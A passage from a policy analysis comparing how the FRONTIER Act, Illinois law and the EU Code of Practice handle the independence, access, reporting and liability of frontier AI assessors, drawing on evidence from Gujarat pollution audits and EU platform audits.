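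The bill bans result-based pay only in its section on compliance audits. The licensing section does not mention fees, so the Under Secretary would have to extend the ban to IVOs through the conflict-of-interest rules. As drafted, the bill guards against result-based pay more firmly in the simpler compliance audits than in IVO assessments, where the assessor has more room for judgement.

Applicants would also submit a plan setting out their tests and measures, how they would recommend fixes and check that developers had made them, how they would keep their methods up to date, and who would do the work. Approval of the plan could considerably strengthen an IVO's position with a developer, because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO that departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. A developer that asked for a shorter test would be asking the IVO to risk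 its whole business, so the IVO could refuse without seeming difficult. An IVO whose approved plan was undemanding would not have this reason to refuse.

An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on conflicts, confidentiality and qualifications. This would close a loophole that *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, in which an independent lead auditor acts as a front for a conflicted subcontractor who does the work. A senior person at the IVO would sign each report and certify that the IVO was qualified and free from conflicts.

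#### Losing a licence

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on any of six findings: the IVO departed from its plan, the plan was misleading, a material change compromised the IVO's independence, its methods became obsolete, it failed in its other duties, or models it verified "fail to achieve or have failed to achieve" acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The last finding does not require a catastrophe, so the Under Secretary could revoke the licence after finding that a developer's safeguards had been inadequate all along.

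An IVO could defend itself by proving that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make those fixes, rather than because of any flaw in the IVO's own work.

Suppose an IVO finds that a model's biological safeguards are easy to bypass, and the developer asks it to leave this out of the report. The IVO loses its licence if it agrees and the weakness later comes to light, but keeps it if it reports the weakness and recommends a sound fix, even if the developer ignores the advice. An IVO under pressure can therefore refuse on the grounds that it would lose its licence if the omission were discovered. Illinois auditors cannot make this argument because they have no licence to lose.

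The defence may also encourage IVOs to report every conceivable weakness, which would protect them but make the serious warnings hard to pick out from the trivial ones. The requirement that recommendations be adequate should limit this somewhat, since a long list of vague cautions would not meet it.

The bill has to rely mainly on the threat of revocation to make IVOs meet their obligations, because it gives them broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its obligations and followed the applicable rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

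Immunity should bring more assessors into the field, since the possible damages would bankrupt most of them. But it applies to claims over losses from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and does not appear to cover a developer's lawsuit over a critical report. An IVO would therefore be better protected against victims' claims after missing a danger than against its client's claims after reporting one.

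### Competing verifiers and the choice of the most lenient

A very large developer would still choose its own IVO from the licensed ones. The section on IVOs does not require rotation, restrict switching, or make a developer explain why it dropped an IVO.

Supporters see competition among IVOs as an advantage. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the IVO model and takes no corporate donations, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The government would set adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk as the single standard, and IVOs would compete to find better ways of checking whether it is met. Those whose work proved unreliable would lose their licences. King, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, also values this flexibility in methods.

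They have a good point. A test that was demanding in 2025 may reveal little about a model released in 2027, and several organisations trying different methods are more likely to notice this than a single organisation following a method set by statute. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats developers choosing their auditors as a much more serious problem, but it also argues for a large and varied pool of auditors, to encourage innovation and avoid relying on a single organisation's judgement.

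The objection is that IVOs would need the government's approval once but clients every year, and clients may prefer an easy assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, and notes that the bias may be unconscious. Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work at organisations that evaluate AI, argue that a system built around developers' priorities can look independent while evaluators work largely on developers' terms.

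The bill's flexibility adds to the problem. The Under Secretary would approve each IVO's plan separately, so two licensed IVOs could use different tests. A developer could ask about both plans and, without breaking any rule, hire the IVO whose tests its models were more likely to pass.

Fathom answers that every IVO must meet the same standard and that lenient ones will lose their licences. How well this works depends on how likely they are to be caught. Suppose a licence is worth $20 million to an IVO in future profits, and going easy on a developer would win it a $2 million contract. The threat of revocation outweighs the contract only if the IVO thinks its chance of losing the licence is greater than one in ten. Catastrophes should be much rarer than that, so someone has to detect weak assessments before anything goes wrong.

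The bill would let the Under Secretary do this by ordering extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier ones. A few unannounced checks each year might raise the risk of discovery enough. However, the bill does not require a different IVO to carry out the second assessment, and the Under Secretary could have the developer obtain it. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were only two or three IVOs, because the remaining ones could not handle all the work. Competition would make it easier to discipline an IVO, because others would be ready to replace it.

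The standard also lacks an agreed method for weighing benefits against risks, so two honest assessors could disagree widely. The official could probably recognise a fraudulent assessment, but would find it much harder to prove that an optimistic one was wrong.

Supporters have acknowledged part of the problem. Fathom wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, instead of only when a catastrophe is imminent. The Government Accountability Office's yearly reports would also cover how independent IVOs are, which might expose a drift towards leniency after a few years.

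Most of Fathom's argument would still hold if someone other than the developer chose the IVO. Several licensed bodies could develop rival methods while a regulator assigned them to developers. They would then compete on how the regulator judged the quality of their work, though regulators can also favour particular bodies unfairly. The case for letting developers choose therefore needs other reasons, such as their knowledge of which assessor suits a particular model or can protect its secrets.

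### The tests that researchers and evaluators propose

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends stricter independence rules than any of these instruments contains. Auditors would keep assurance work separate from consulting and avoid material dependence on one client's fees. People moving between auditors and developers would observe cooling-off periods. Public registers would record auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

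The paper allows exceptions because experts are scarce. For example, someone who had recently left a developer could work on its audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but could not lead it. The paper also says that some borderline cases remain unsettled, such as auditors who own index funds that include AI companies. It is also unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests covers such funds.

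AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, mainly covers the conditions of each evaluation. Adan and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum conditions on access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. SecureBio, which helped to develop AEF-1, says that in applying the standard it charges some companies enough to cover its costs, takes no payment from others, and discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It also says that it never accepts funding that depends on the results, lets no developer control its organisation or finances, decides its own methods, and reports when it thinks it had too little access to judge a model properly.

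METR's own policy is similar. It tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. Disclosure suits small organisations whose staff inevitably know people at the companies they assess. But it leaves readers to decide how much a conflict matters, and it doesn't stop a developer from hiring an evaluator that discloses a troubling one.

Lawmakers have adopted some of these tests. The federal bill's compliance audits would follow the Illinois column below.

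| Proposed test | Illinois audit | EU Code's definition | FRONTIER Act's IVO licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares in the client | Yes, for the auditing firm | Only if they create dependence | Left to future rules |
| No pay tied to results | Yes | Implied by freedom from control | Left to future rules |
| Limit on revenue from one client | No | Bars financial dependence but gives no figure | IVOs report revenue; no limit yet |
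| No consulting for the client | No explicit ban | No explicit ban | Left to future rules |
| Cooling-off period for staff | No | No | Left to future rules |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Yes, in the audit report | Requires a policy, not disclosure | Funding reports and a signed certificate |
| Lead assessor signs the findings | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois adopted the tests that an official can check by reading a contract, a share register or a signature page. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence from financial auditing that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improves results. The tests that Illinois left out would make auditors less eager to please their clients, but would also leave fewer auditors available. For example, a two-year cooling-off period could exclude many people who have recently built frontier models.

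California will instead vet assessors without requiring anyone to hire them. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Sen. McNerney's office, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary system under the state's Government Operations Agency. Kalkar and colleagues write that organisations can earn recognition as IVOs by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods, and that AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. CIO Dive reports that the registry will include standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

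In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot with up to five approved IVOs. Companies have a reason to use them because a verified company can cite the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. Only a favourable result is worth citing, so a company would have the usual incentive to look for a lenient IVO, but it could choose only from the state's list.

Official recognition could help an evaluator bargain, because the evaluator would no longer need a developer's endorsement to prove its competence. The effect would be much stronger if a law also required developers to hire recognized evaluators. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, but its audit subsection lets them choose one that no state has vetted.

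## Access to the developer and the route of the report

In Illinois, even an auditor that no state has vetted will have a legal right to see the developer's documents, which METR did not have at Anthropic. That right may be worth more than a higher fee, because money pays for staff and computing but cannot recreate a test log that only the developer holds. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom complained that the public relies almost entirely on what developers "choose to tell us".

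Legal rights also make some terms non-negotiable. If a developer must give two rival evaluators the same documents, it gains less by choosing the one that would have accepted fewer. And an assessor that must send its findings to a regulator cannot win a contract by promising to withhold them.

### What each assessor may see

The access clauses differ partly because the assessors do different jobs. The EU Code has one clause for evaluators that a signatory commissions before release and another, in Measure 3.5, for other outsiders who study the model afterwards.

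| | Illinois auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO | EU evaluator commissioned before release | EU evaluators after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Unredacted materials and records | Model specifications, training data and past test results, as appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Staff | Not mentioned | Yes | Engineering support | Not mentioned |
| Model | Not mentioned | "Systems" | Yes, including the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes, including the version with the fewest safeguards |
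| Time | No minimum | No minimum | At least 20 business days in most cases | No minimum |
| Account of limits on access | Report describes the information reviewed | Report must describe material limits | AI Office receives a description of the access given | Not mentioned |

To check whether a developer ran a promised test, an Illinois auditor would want the test log, an interview with the engineer who ran it and perhaps access to the model. Of these, the Act clearly covers only the log. The federal bill's compliance audits would follow Illinois closely, but the U.S. House of Representatives text also requires the developer to provide "records, personnel, systems" in good time.

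Illinois also lets developers forbid auditors from copying material or taking notes, require them to review it on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality. These restrictions have a good purpose, because attackers could use material kept on an auditor's laptop. But an auditor without copies or notes would struggle to defend a finding that the developer later disputed. The Act doesn't require developers to choose the least restrictive protocol that would work.

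An IVO would be better placed. The bill limits a developer to "reasonable" protocols that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It also requires each IVO to keep the materials supporting its reports for at least five years, so a developer could hardly ban all copying.

The difference in enforcement is larger. The Illinois General Assembly listed the breaches that lead to a fine, and obstructing an auditor isn't among them. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit without proper access doesn't meet the law's requirements, but a court might disagree. Under the federal bill, a very large developer that denied an IVO access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day and a court order, and the IVO could itself refer the violation to the US attorney general. An IVO told to wait a month for a test log could therefore credibly threaten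 to refer the developer.

Even a strong access right helps only if the assessor uses it. An IVO receives what it requests, and how much is "reasonably necessary" depends on the methods in its plan. A lenient IVO could request little and truthfully report that the developer had refused nothing.

The records also have to exist. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. An IVO that asked why a developer had released a risky model might get a memo written after it asked. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to record the key decisions in their risk assessments, but for the AI Office, not for evaluators.

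#### Staff who talk to assessors

The right to interview staff is less useful if they fear the consequences of speaking openly, as some might after OpenAI's dismissals. According to DLA Piper, the June draft of the federal legislation contained a section on whistleblowers. The July bill has no such section, and *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the non-profit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

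Illinois protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a substantial danger. The outside auditor is not on that list, so an engineer who told the auditor about a skipped test would have to rely on other law for protection.

#### Evaluators commissioned under the EU Code

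The Code gives evaluators more access to the model than to the company. Where appropriate, they can examine a model's internal activations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They can also test a version with few or no safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards.

The 20 business days may be the most useful term. The Code gives this period only as an example, so a developer could argue that a simple test needs less. But evaluators often get only days at present, and an evaluator that asks for four weeks can now cite a text the developer has signed. The FRONTIER Act would set no such minimum. King expects developers to avoid IVOs with a reputation for being slow, which could also put pressure on thorough IVOs.

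The Code by Samwald and colleagues also bars signatories from storing or analysing an external evaluator's test inputs and outputs without its express permission. Without that rule, a developer could study the questions and prepare its next model for them. Developers still have some say over who takes part, because the Code has them run background checks on contractors who might gain access to unreleased model parameters.

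### Access without a contract

Measure 3.5 of the Code lets some evaluators work without having the developer as a client. After releasing a model, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, that version's chain of thought and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt for any risk on which it qualifies as similarly safe. Evaluators apply for access, and the signatory selects them using criteria it must publish.

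Access after release improves an evaluator's outside option. If a developer rejects the evaluator's terms before release, the evaluator can apply for access afterwards and look for whatever the chosen evaluator missed. The developer has to consider this when choosing an evaluator, since a superficial evaluation could look bad within months.

The developer still chooses which applicants to accept, and the Code does not define an adequate number. Published criteria make an arbitrary rejection easier to spot but do not give rejected evaluators a way to appeal. Evaluators must also fund their own staff, which suits groups with donors better than those that need to cover their costs.

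Those who get in receive a promise that no American instrument offers. The signatory will take no "legal or technical retaliation" over their testing or the findings they publish, which should rule out lawsuits and blocked accounts. They have to meet five conditions:

- they do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- they do not intentionally misuse confidential user data
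- they do not use their access for activities that seriously endanger the public
- they do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- they follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The last condition could have let developers block publication, so the Code limits the delay to 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. Six weeks is a long time for a fast-moving product, but it is better than the terms of METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked permanently. The Code does not specify who decides that a case is exceptional, so a developer might try to interpret the exception broadly.

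The promise may not stop a developer from refusing an evaluator's next application, because a refusal is not clearly a form of legal or technical retaliation. It also may not protect evaluators commissioned before release, because it appears in the measure on monitoring after release. An evaluator that suffered retaliation could complain to the AI Office, but would probably find it hard to sue over a voluntary code it had not signed.

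### A critical finding in Illinois

Imagine a developer whose framework commits it to retest a model's safeguards against hackers after every major update. It skips the retest after one update, and the safeguards no longer work well.

An Illinois auditor that notices a missing test log must describe this deviation in its report if it is material, explain the reasons for it, and add any recommendations for improving the developer's processes. The auditor does not have to find out whether the safeguards still work, because it is auditing compliance. The lead auditor signs the report and delivers it to the developer.

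The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and a high-level summary of the findings, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act gives the auditor no faster route to either office, even if the weak safeguards are in use the whole time.

The developer also decides what to redact. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state can ask for the report but is entitled only to the redacted version. If the attorney general suspected that the developer had cited cybersecurity to hide the skipped retest, the office would have to challenge the redaction without having read the redacted text.

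The Act exempts any unredacted report or auditor's working papers that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain the full text sometimes. However, it gives them no way to get these documents. A lawsuit presumably would, but the attorney general would need grounds to start one.

The auditor knows what the full report contains, but confidentiality terms may prevent it from telling anyone. The Act lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a skipped test does not qualify because the definition mostly requires death, injury or other serious harm. An auditor that wanted the right to correct a misleading summary would have to negotiate for it, as METR did for the right to disclose how much Anthropic had redacted.

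Illinois does limit how far a developer can misrepresent an audit. The auditor's certified findings are in writing, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward. The developer also breaks the law if it makes materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If it published a favorable summary of a critical report, anyone who compared the two would have evidence against it.

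### The same finding under the FRONTIER Act

An IVO's job is to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, so it would test them and find them weak whether or not the developer had kept its promise to retest.

Each independent verification organization (IVO) would decide how often to report based on the risks, but it would have to report at least every six months, so it would not need to wait for a yearly audit to report a problem. A developer could not count on a bad report arriving after an important launch, and an IVO that expected to lose its contract could file its findings first.

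The report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It would have to list any material weakness and recommend fixes, and a senior person at the IVO would certify that it left out nothing material. The bill does not stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft, so the two could still negotiate over wording before any official saw it. However, a developer that asked the IVO to delete something material would be asking the senior person to sign a false certificate.

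A fixed timetable follows:

| Time after the developer receives the report | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 14 days | Developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| Within 7 days of that reply | IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| Within 30 days | Developer sends the Under Secretary the key findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |

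The signed opinion gives the IVO a second chance to raise its concerns. A developer that promised to "look into" the weak safeguards would have to forward the IVO's professional judgment that this was not enough. If the IVO later learned that a promise had been misleading, or that a new capability had invalidated its earlier approval, it would have seven days to send both parties a supplemental report.

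The bill would make it unlawful for a developer not to respond to the IVO, but the section on IVOs does not require the developer to adopt the recommended fixes or hold back the model in the meantime. The Under Secretary's rules, which must cover when corrective action is mandatory, could fill this gap. ARI complains that, as written, the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat.

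#### Imminent catastrophic risk

The exception would apply if an IVO determined that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would then have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

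No private assessor has anything like this power today. The Secretary could decline to act, but the possibility of a referral would give a developer good reason to fix a serious weakness within days. It would also give the developer good reason to prefer an IVO that was slow to call a risk imminent. The duty begins only when the IVO determines that a risk is imminent, and the bill's definition, a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, leaves the IVO a lot of discretion.

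#### Who sees the full report

The developer would prepare the public version of an IVO's report, as in Illinois, but two officials could check it against the original. The Under Secretary would already have the report, and the US attorney general could request the full text and supporting materials. Either official, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, could ask for a review of a redaction that seemed too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The IVO would have no right to request a review.

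The public might learn less under the federal bill than it would in Illinois. The bill adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the grounds for redaction. It is sensible to hide details that could help hackers, and redactions must go no further than reasonably necessary, but a developer could also use this ground to hide a finding that its safeguards fail. IVO reports held by the Under Secretary would also be exempt from freedom of information requests.

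When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company's redactions kept readers from weighing much of the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official could see what a developer had removed from an IVO's report, even if the public could not.

Reports from the bill's compliance audits would take a slower route. The auditor would report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish, as in Illinois. But a developer that redacted the report would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Another clause gives the Under Secretary only the redacted report on request, so the drafters still need to reconcile the two clauses.

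### The route to the AI Office

In Europe, the developer sends the evaluator's findings to the regulator. A signatory writes a Model Report before placing a model on the market, describing the risks and why it considers them acceptable. It must attach any available reports from its external evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and explain whether and how their input affected its decision to proceed. The AI Office receives all this without redactions, unless national security law requires them.

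A developer could try to avoid attaching a critical report by never asking for one in writing. This probably wouldn't work, because the Model Report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The signatory must also either describe the access and resources it gave the evaluators or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. An evaluator with a complaint about access would want to tell the AI Office directly, but the signatory chooses between the two options.

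A signatory need not send the AI Office the report until the model goes on sale, and may take up to 15 business days longer if it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. An evaluator's warning could therefore reach the regulator after the public has the model.

The Code directs signatories to attach external reports in a way that lets evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings". This wording favours evaluators, but it does not clearly override a contract in which an evaluator has agreed not to disclose its findings. Signatories themselves need only publish a summary of their Model Report where this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

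### Replacing the assessor afterwards

None of these instruments guarantees that an evaluator who criticises a developer will be hired again. EU signatories must explain their choice of evaluator using the Code's qualification criteria, but they don't have to explain why they dropped the previous one.

Replacing an IVO would help a developer less under the FRONTIER Act, because the Under Secretary would already have the findings. If a new IVO declared the same safeguards adequate a month later, the Under Secretary would have reason to question the change. The Under Secretary could then order an extra assessment, and the bill allows that order to go either to the developer or directly to "a licensed IVO", wording that does not exclude the IVO the developer has just dismissed. The dismissed IVO might even be able to demand the records it needed, since developers owe access to "an IVO", not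 only to one they have retained. A court could read these clauses more narrowly.

In Illinois, a developer risks less by dismissing its auditor, because the state would have only a redacted report and the old auditor's working papers would probably remain covered by the confidentiality terms.

The EU Code hints at broader protection in one place. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is that signatories do not retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work for the signatory. Its examples of retaliation include termination and legal action. A commissioned evaluator might fit that description, but signatories may consider this indicator of good culture without being required to follow it.

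### Immunity for IVOs

The FRONTIER Act also gives IVOs immunity from victims' lawsuits, a protection they could hardly obtain by bargaining. An earlier proposal, Ball's (2025) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead have shielded privately certified developers from liability for their customers' misuse of models. By June 2026, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the federal discussion draft had a liability shield for the IVOs themselves.

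Victims could still sue over death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, but not over lost property. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $1 billion of property but hurt nobody, the owners could not recover their losses from the IVO, even if it had knowingly approved broken safeguards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not mention the immunity in its section-by-section summary of the bill.

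Besides bringing more assessors into the field, the shield could help keep them independent. Without it, a small IVO might ask the developer to cover any damages, and an IVO that relied on its client to avoid bankruptcy would be poorly placed to criticise that client.

The drawback of immunity is that it gives an independent verification organization (IVO) less reason to be careful. Suppose an extra test costs $500,000 and lowers by one in a thousand the chance of missing a flaw that would cause $1 billion in damage. The test prevents $1 million of harm on average, so it is worth running. An IVO that had to pay for all the harm would run it, but an immune IVO would save nothing in damages and might skip it.

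However, liability would not have solved this problem for a small IVO. An IVO with $20 million in assets could never pay more than that, so the test would reduce its expected damages by only $20,000. The immunity matters most for assessors that could pay a large claim, such as big accounting firms, or whose insurers would insist on careful work. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for required liability insurance on similar grounds, because it would put insurers' own capital behind risk assessments.

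Fathom points out that an immune IVO could still lose its licence, but it would then lose only its future business, the value of which may be tiny compared with the damage from a catastrophe. During the debate on the June draft, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the basic design a step in the right direction but wanted a sharper accountability structure for IVOs, according to ITIF's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything in their reports, but its fines for breaches of the IVO section apply only to developers.

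Auditors in Illinois would have no immunity, so both victims and clients could sue them under ordinary law. Measure 3.5 of the EU Code does the reverse of the federal shield, since it restrains developers from suing evaluators who test their released models but leaves victims' claims to ordinary law.

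## Evidence from other fields in which the inspected party hires its inspector

No frontier developer has yet had to undergo an audit under an American AI law, so nobody can observe how auditors behave under one. But laws in other fields have already created demand for private assessors whom the assessed company chooses and pays. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call such assessors "second-party" because they have a contract with the company they judge, and reserve "third-party" for those without one. The best evidence on second-party assessors comes from factories in India, large online platforms in the EU and employers in New York City.

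### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. The auditor then sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

On paper, Gujarat supervised its auditors more closely than Illinois will. The regulator certified each audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a team could take on at most 15 plants a year. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

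These rules did not produce reliable audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. Auditors could charge so little because many skipped some of the measurements.

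Price competition therefore did more damage than simple bargaining theory predicts. Fees should stop falling at the cost of the work, but an auditor that makes up its readings has hardly any costs. A very low fee for a frontier AI audit would also be a warning sign, though readers in Illinois won't see the fee.

#### The experiment

In 2009 the regulator let the researchers change the system for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose the plants at random. The other 240 kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the 233 plants in the new system, four things changed:

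- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

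Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors had apparently picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

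The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so better auditors joining that system cannot explain the result. Certified professionals in Gujarat filed false reports under one set of terms and much more honest ones under another. This matters for laws that rely on vetting assessors, as California's new register and the EU Code's qualification tests do.

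Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre to which the four economists belong, puts the fall at 28%. The estimate depends partly on a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

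Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

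#### How much the choice of auditor mattered

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, because the researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

They also doubted that any one of the changes would work alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no risk of a repeat visit could keep the extra money and still invent the readings. Repeat visits would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work. An auditor assigned at random would still skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

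There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of two of the changes. When the accuracy payments began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But every plant in the new system got these payments at the same time, so something else that changed at the start of that year might explain the rise. The researchers also found tentative signs that repeat visits had a separate effect. At plants in the old system, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit, perhaps because they realised such visits could happen there too.

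The evidence from Gujarat for having regulators choose AI assessors is therefore weaker than it first appears. It also gives little support for letting developers choose and relying on licences. Under Gujarat's old system, companies freely chose among certified auditors who could lose their certification, but nobody checked the auditors' work, and the system failed badly. The FRONTIER Act would combine licences and free choice with occasional repeat assessments, which the researchers did not test together.

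Gujarat acted on this evidence. According to J-PAL, the state launched software in 2015 that randomly assigns auditors to plants across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits that also call for random assignment. But those rules leave the fees to later guidelines and still refer in two places to audits that the company assigns to an auditor, so it is unclear how much choice companies will keep.

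The researchers estimated the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits, very tentatively, at $7,300. They studied it for only two years and warned that the gains could shrink if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires the provider of any service that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to hire and pay an independent auditor every year. These providers include Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, and X, which has shared an owner with xAI since 2025. The DSA audits therefore show how some of the companies that will buy AI audits have already treated auditors.

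The DSA's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, it must recommend improvements, and the platform must adopt them or explain in a published report why it has not.

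Most platforms hired large accounting firms. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. X hired FTI Consulting.

#### Mostly negative reports, mostly positive findings

The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. The auditors did not approve everything, even though the platforms paid them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the opinions in the first two rounds.

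| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG performs some of these audits, so it benefits if the field looks rigorous. The counts also depend on how one sorts qualified opinions. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 first-round reports as negative, while the KPMG analysis counts 16. By either count, most platforms paid for a report with an unfavourable overall verdict.

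That verdict is harsher than the findings behind it, because a few failures are enough to make the overall opinion negative. Auditors were also much more willing to find fault with some duties than with others. In the second round, 43% of reports gave a negative opinion on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it. An auditor can check compliance with that duty by looking at the messages.

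Articles 34 and 35 are much vaguer. They require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health or elections, and are the closest to what frontier AI laws cover. Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that X was the only platform to receive a negative opinion on these articles. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk. They tended to recommend clearer policies and better paperwork.

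Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search advised the platforms to write clearer policies on when to do these assessments. In those recommendations, the auditors did not identify any launch for which a platform should have done an assessment but had not.

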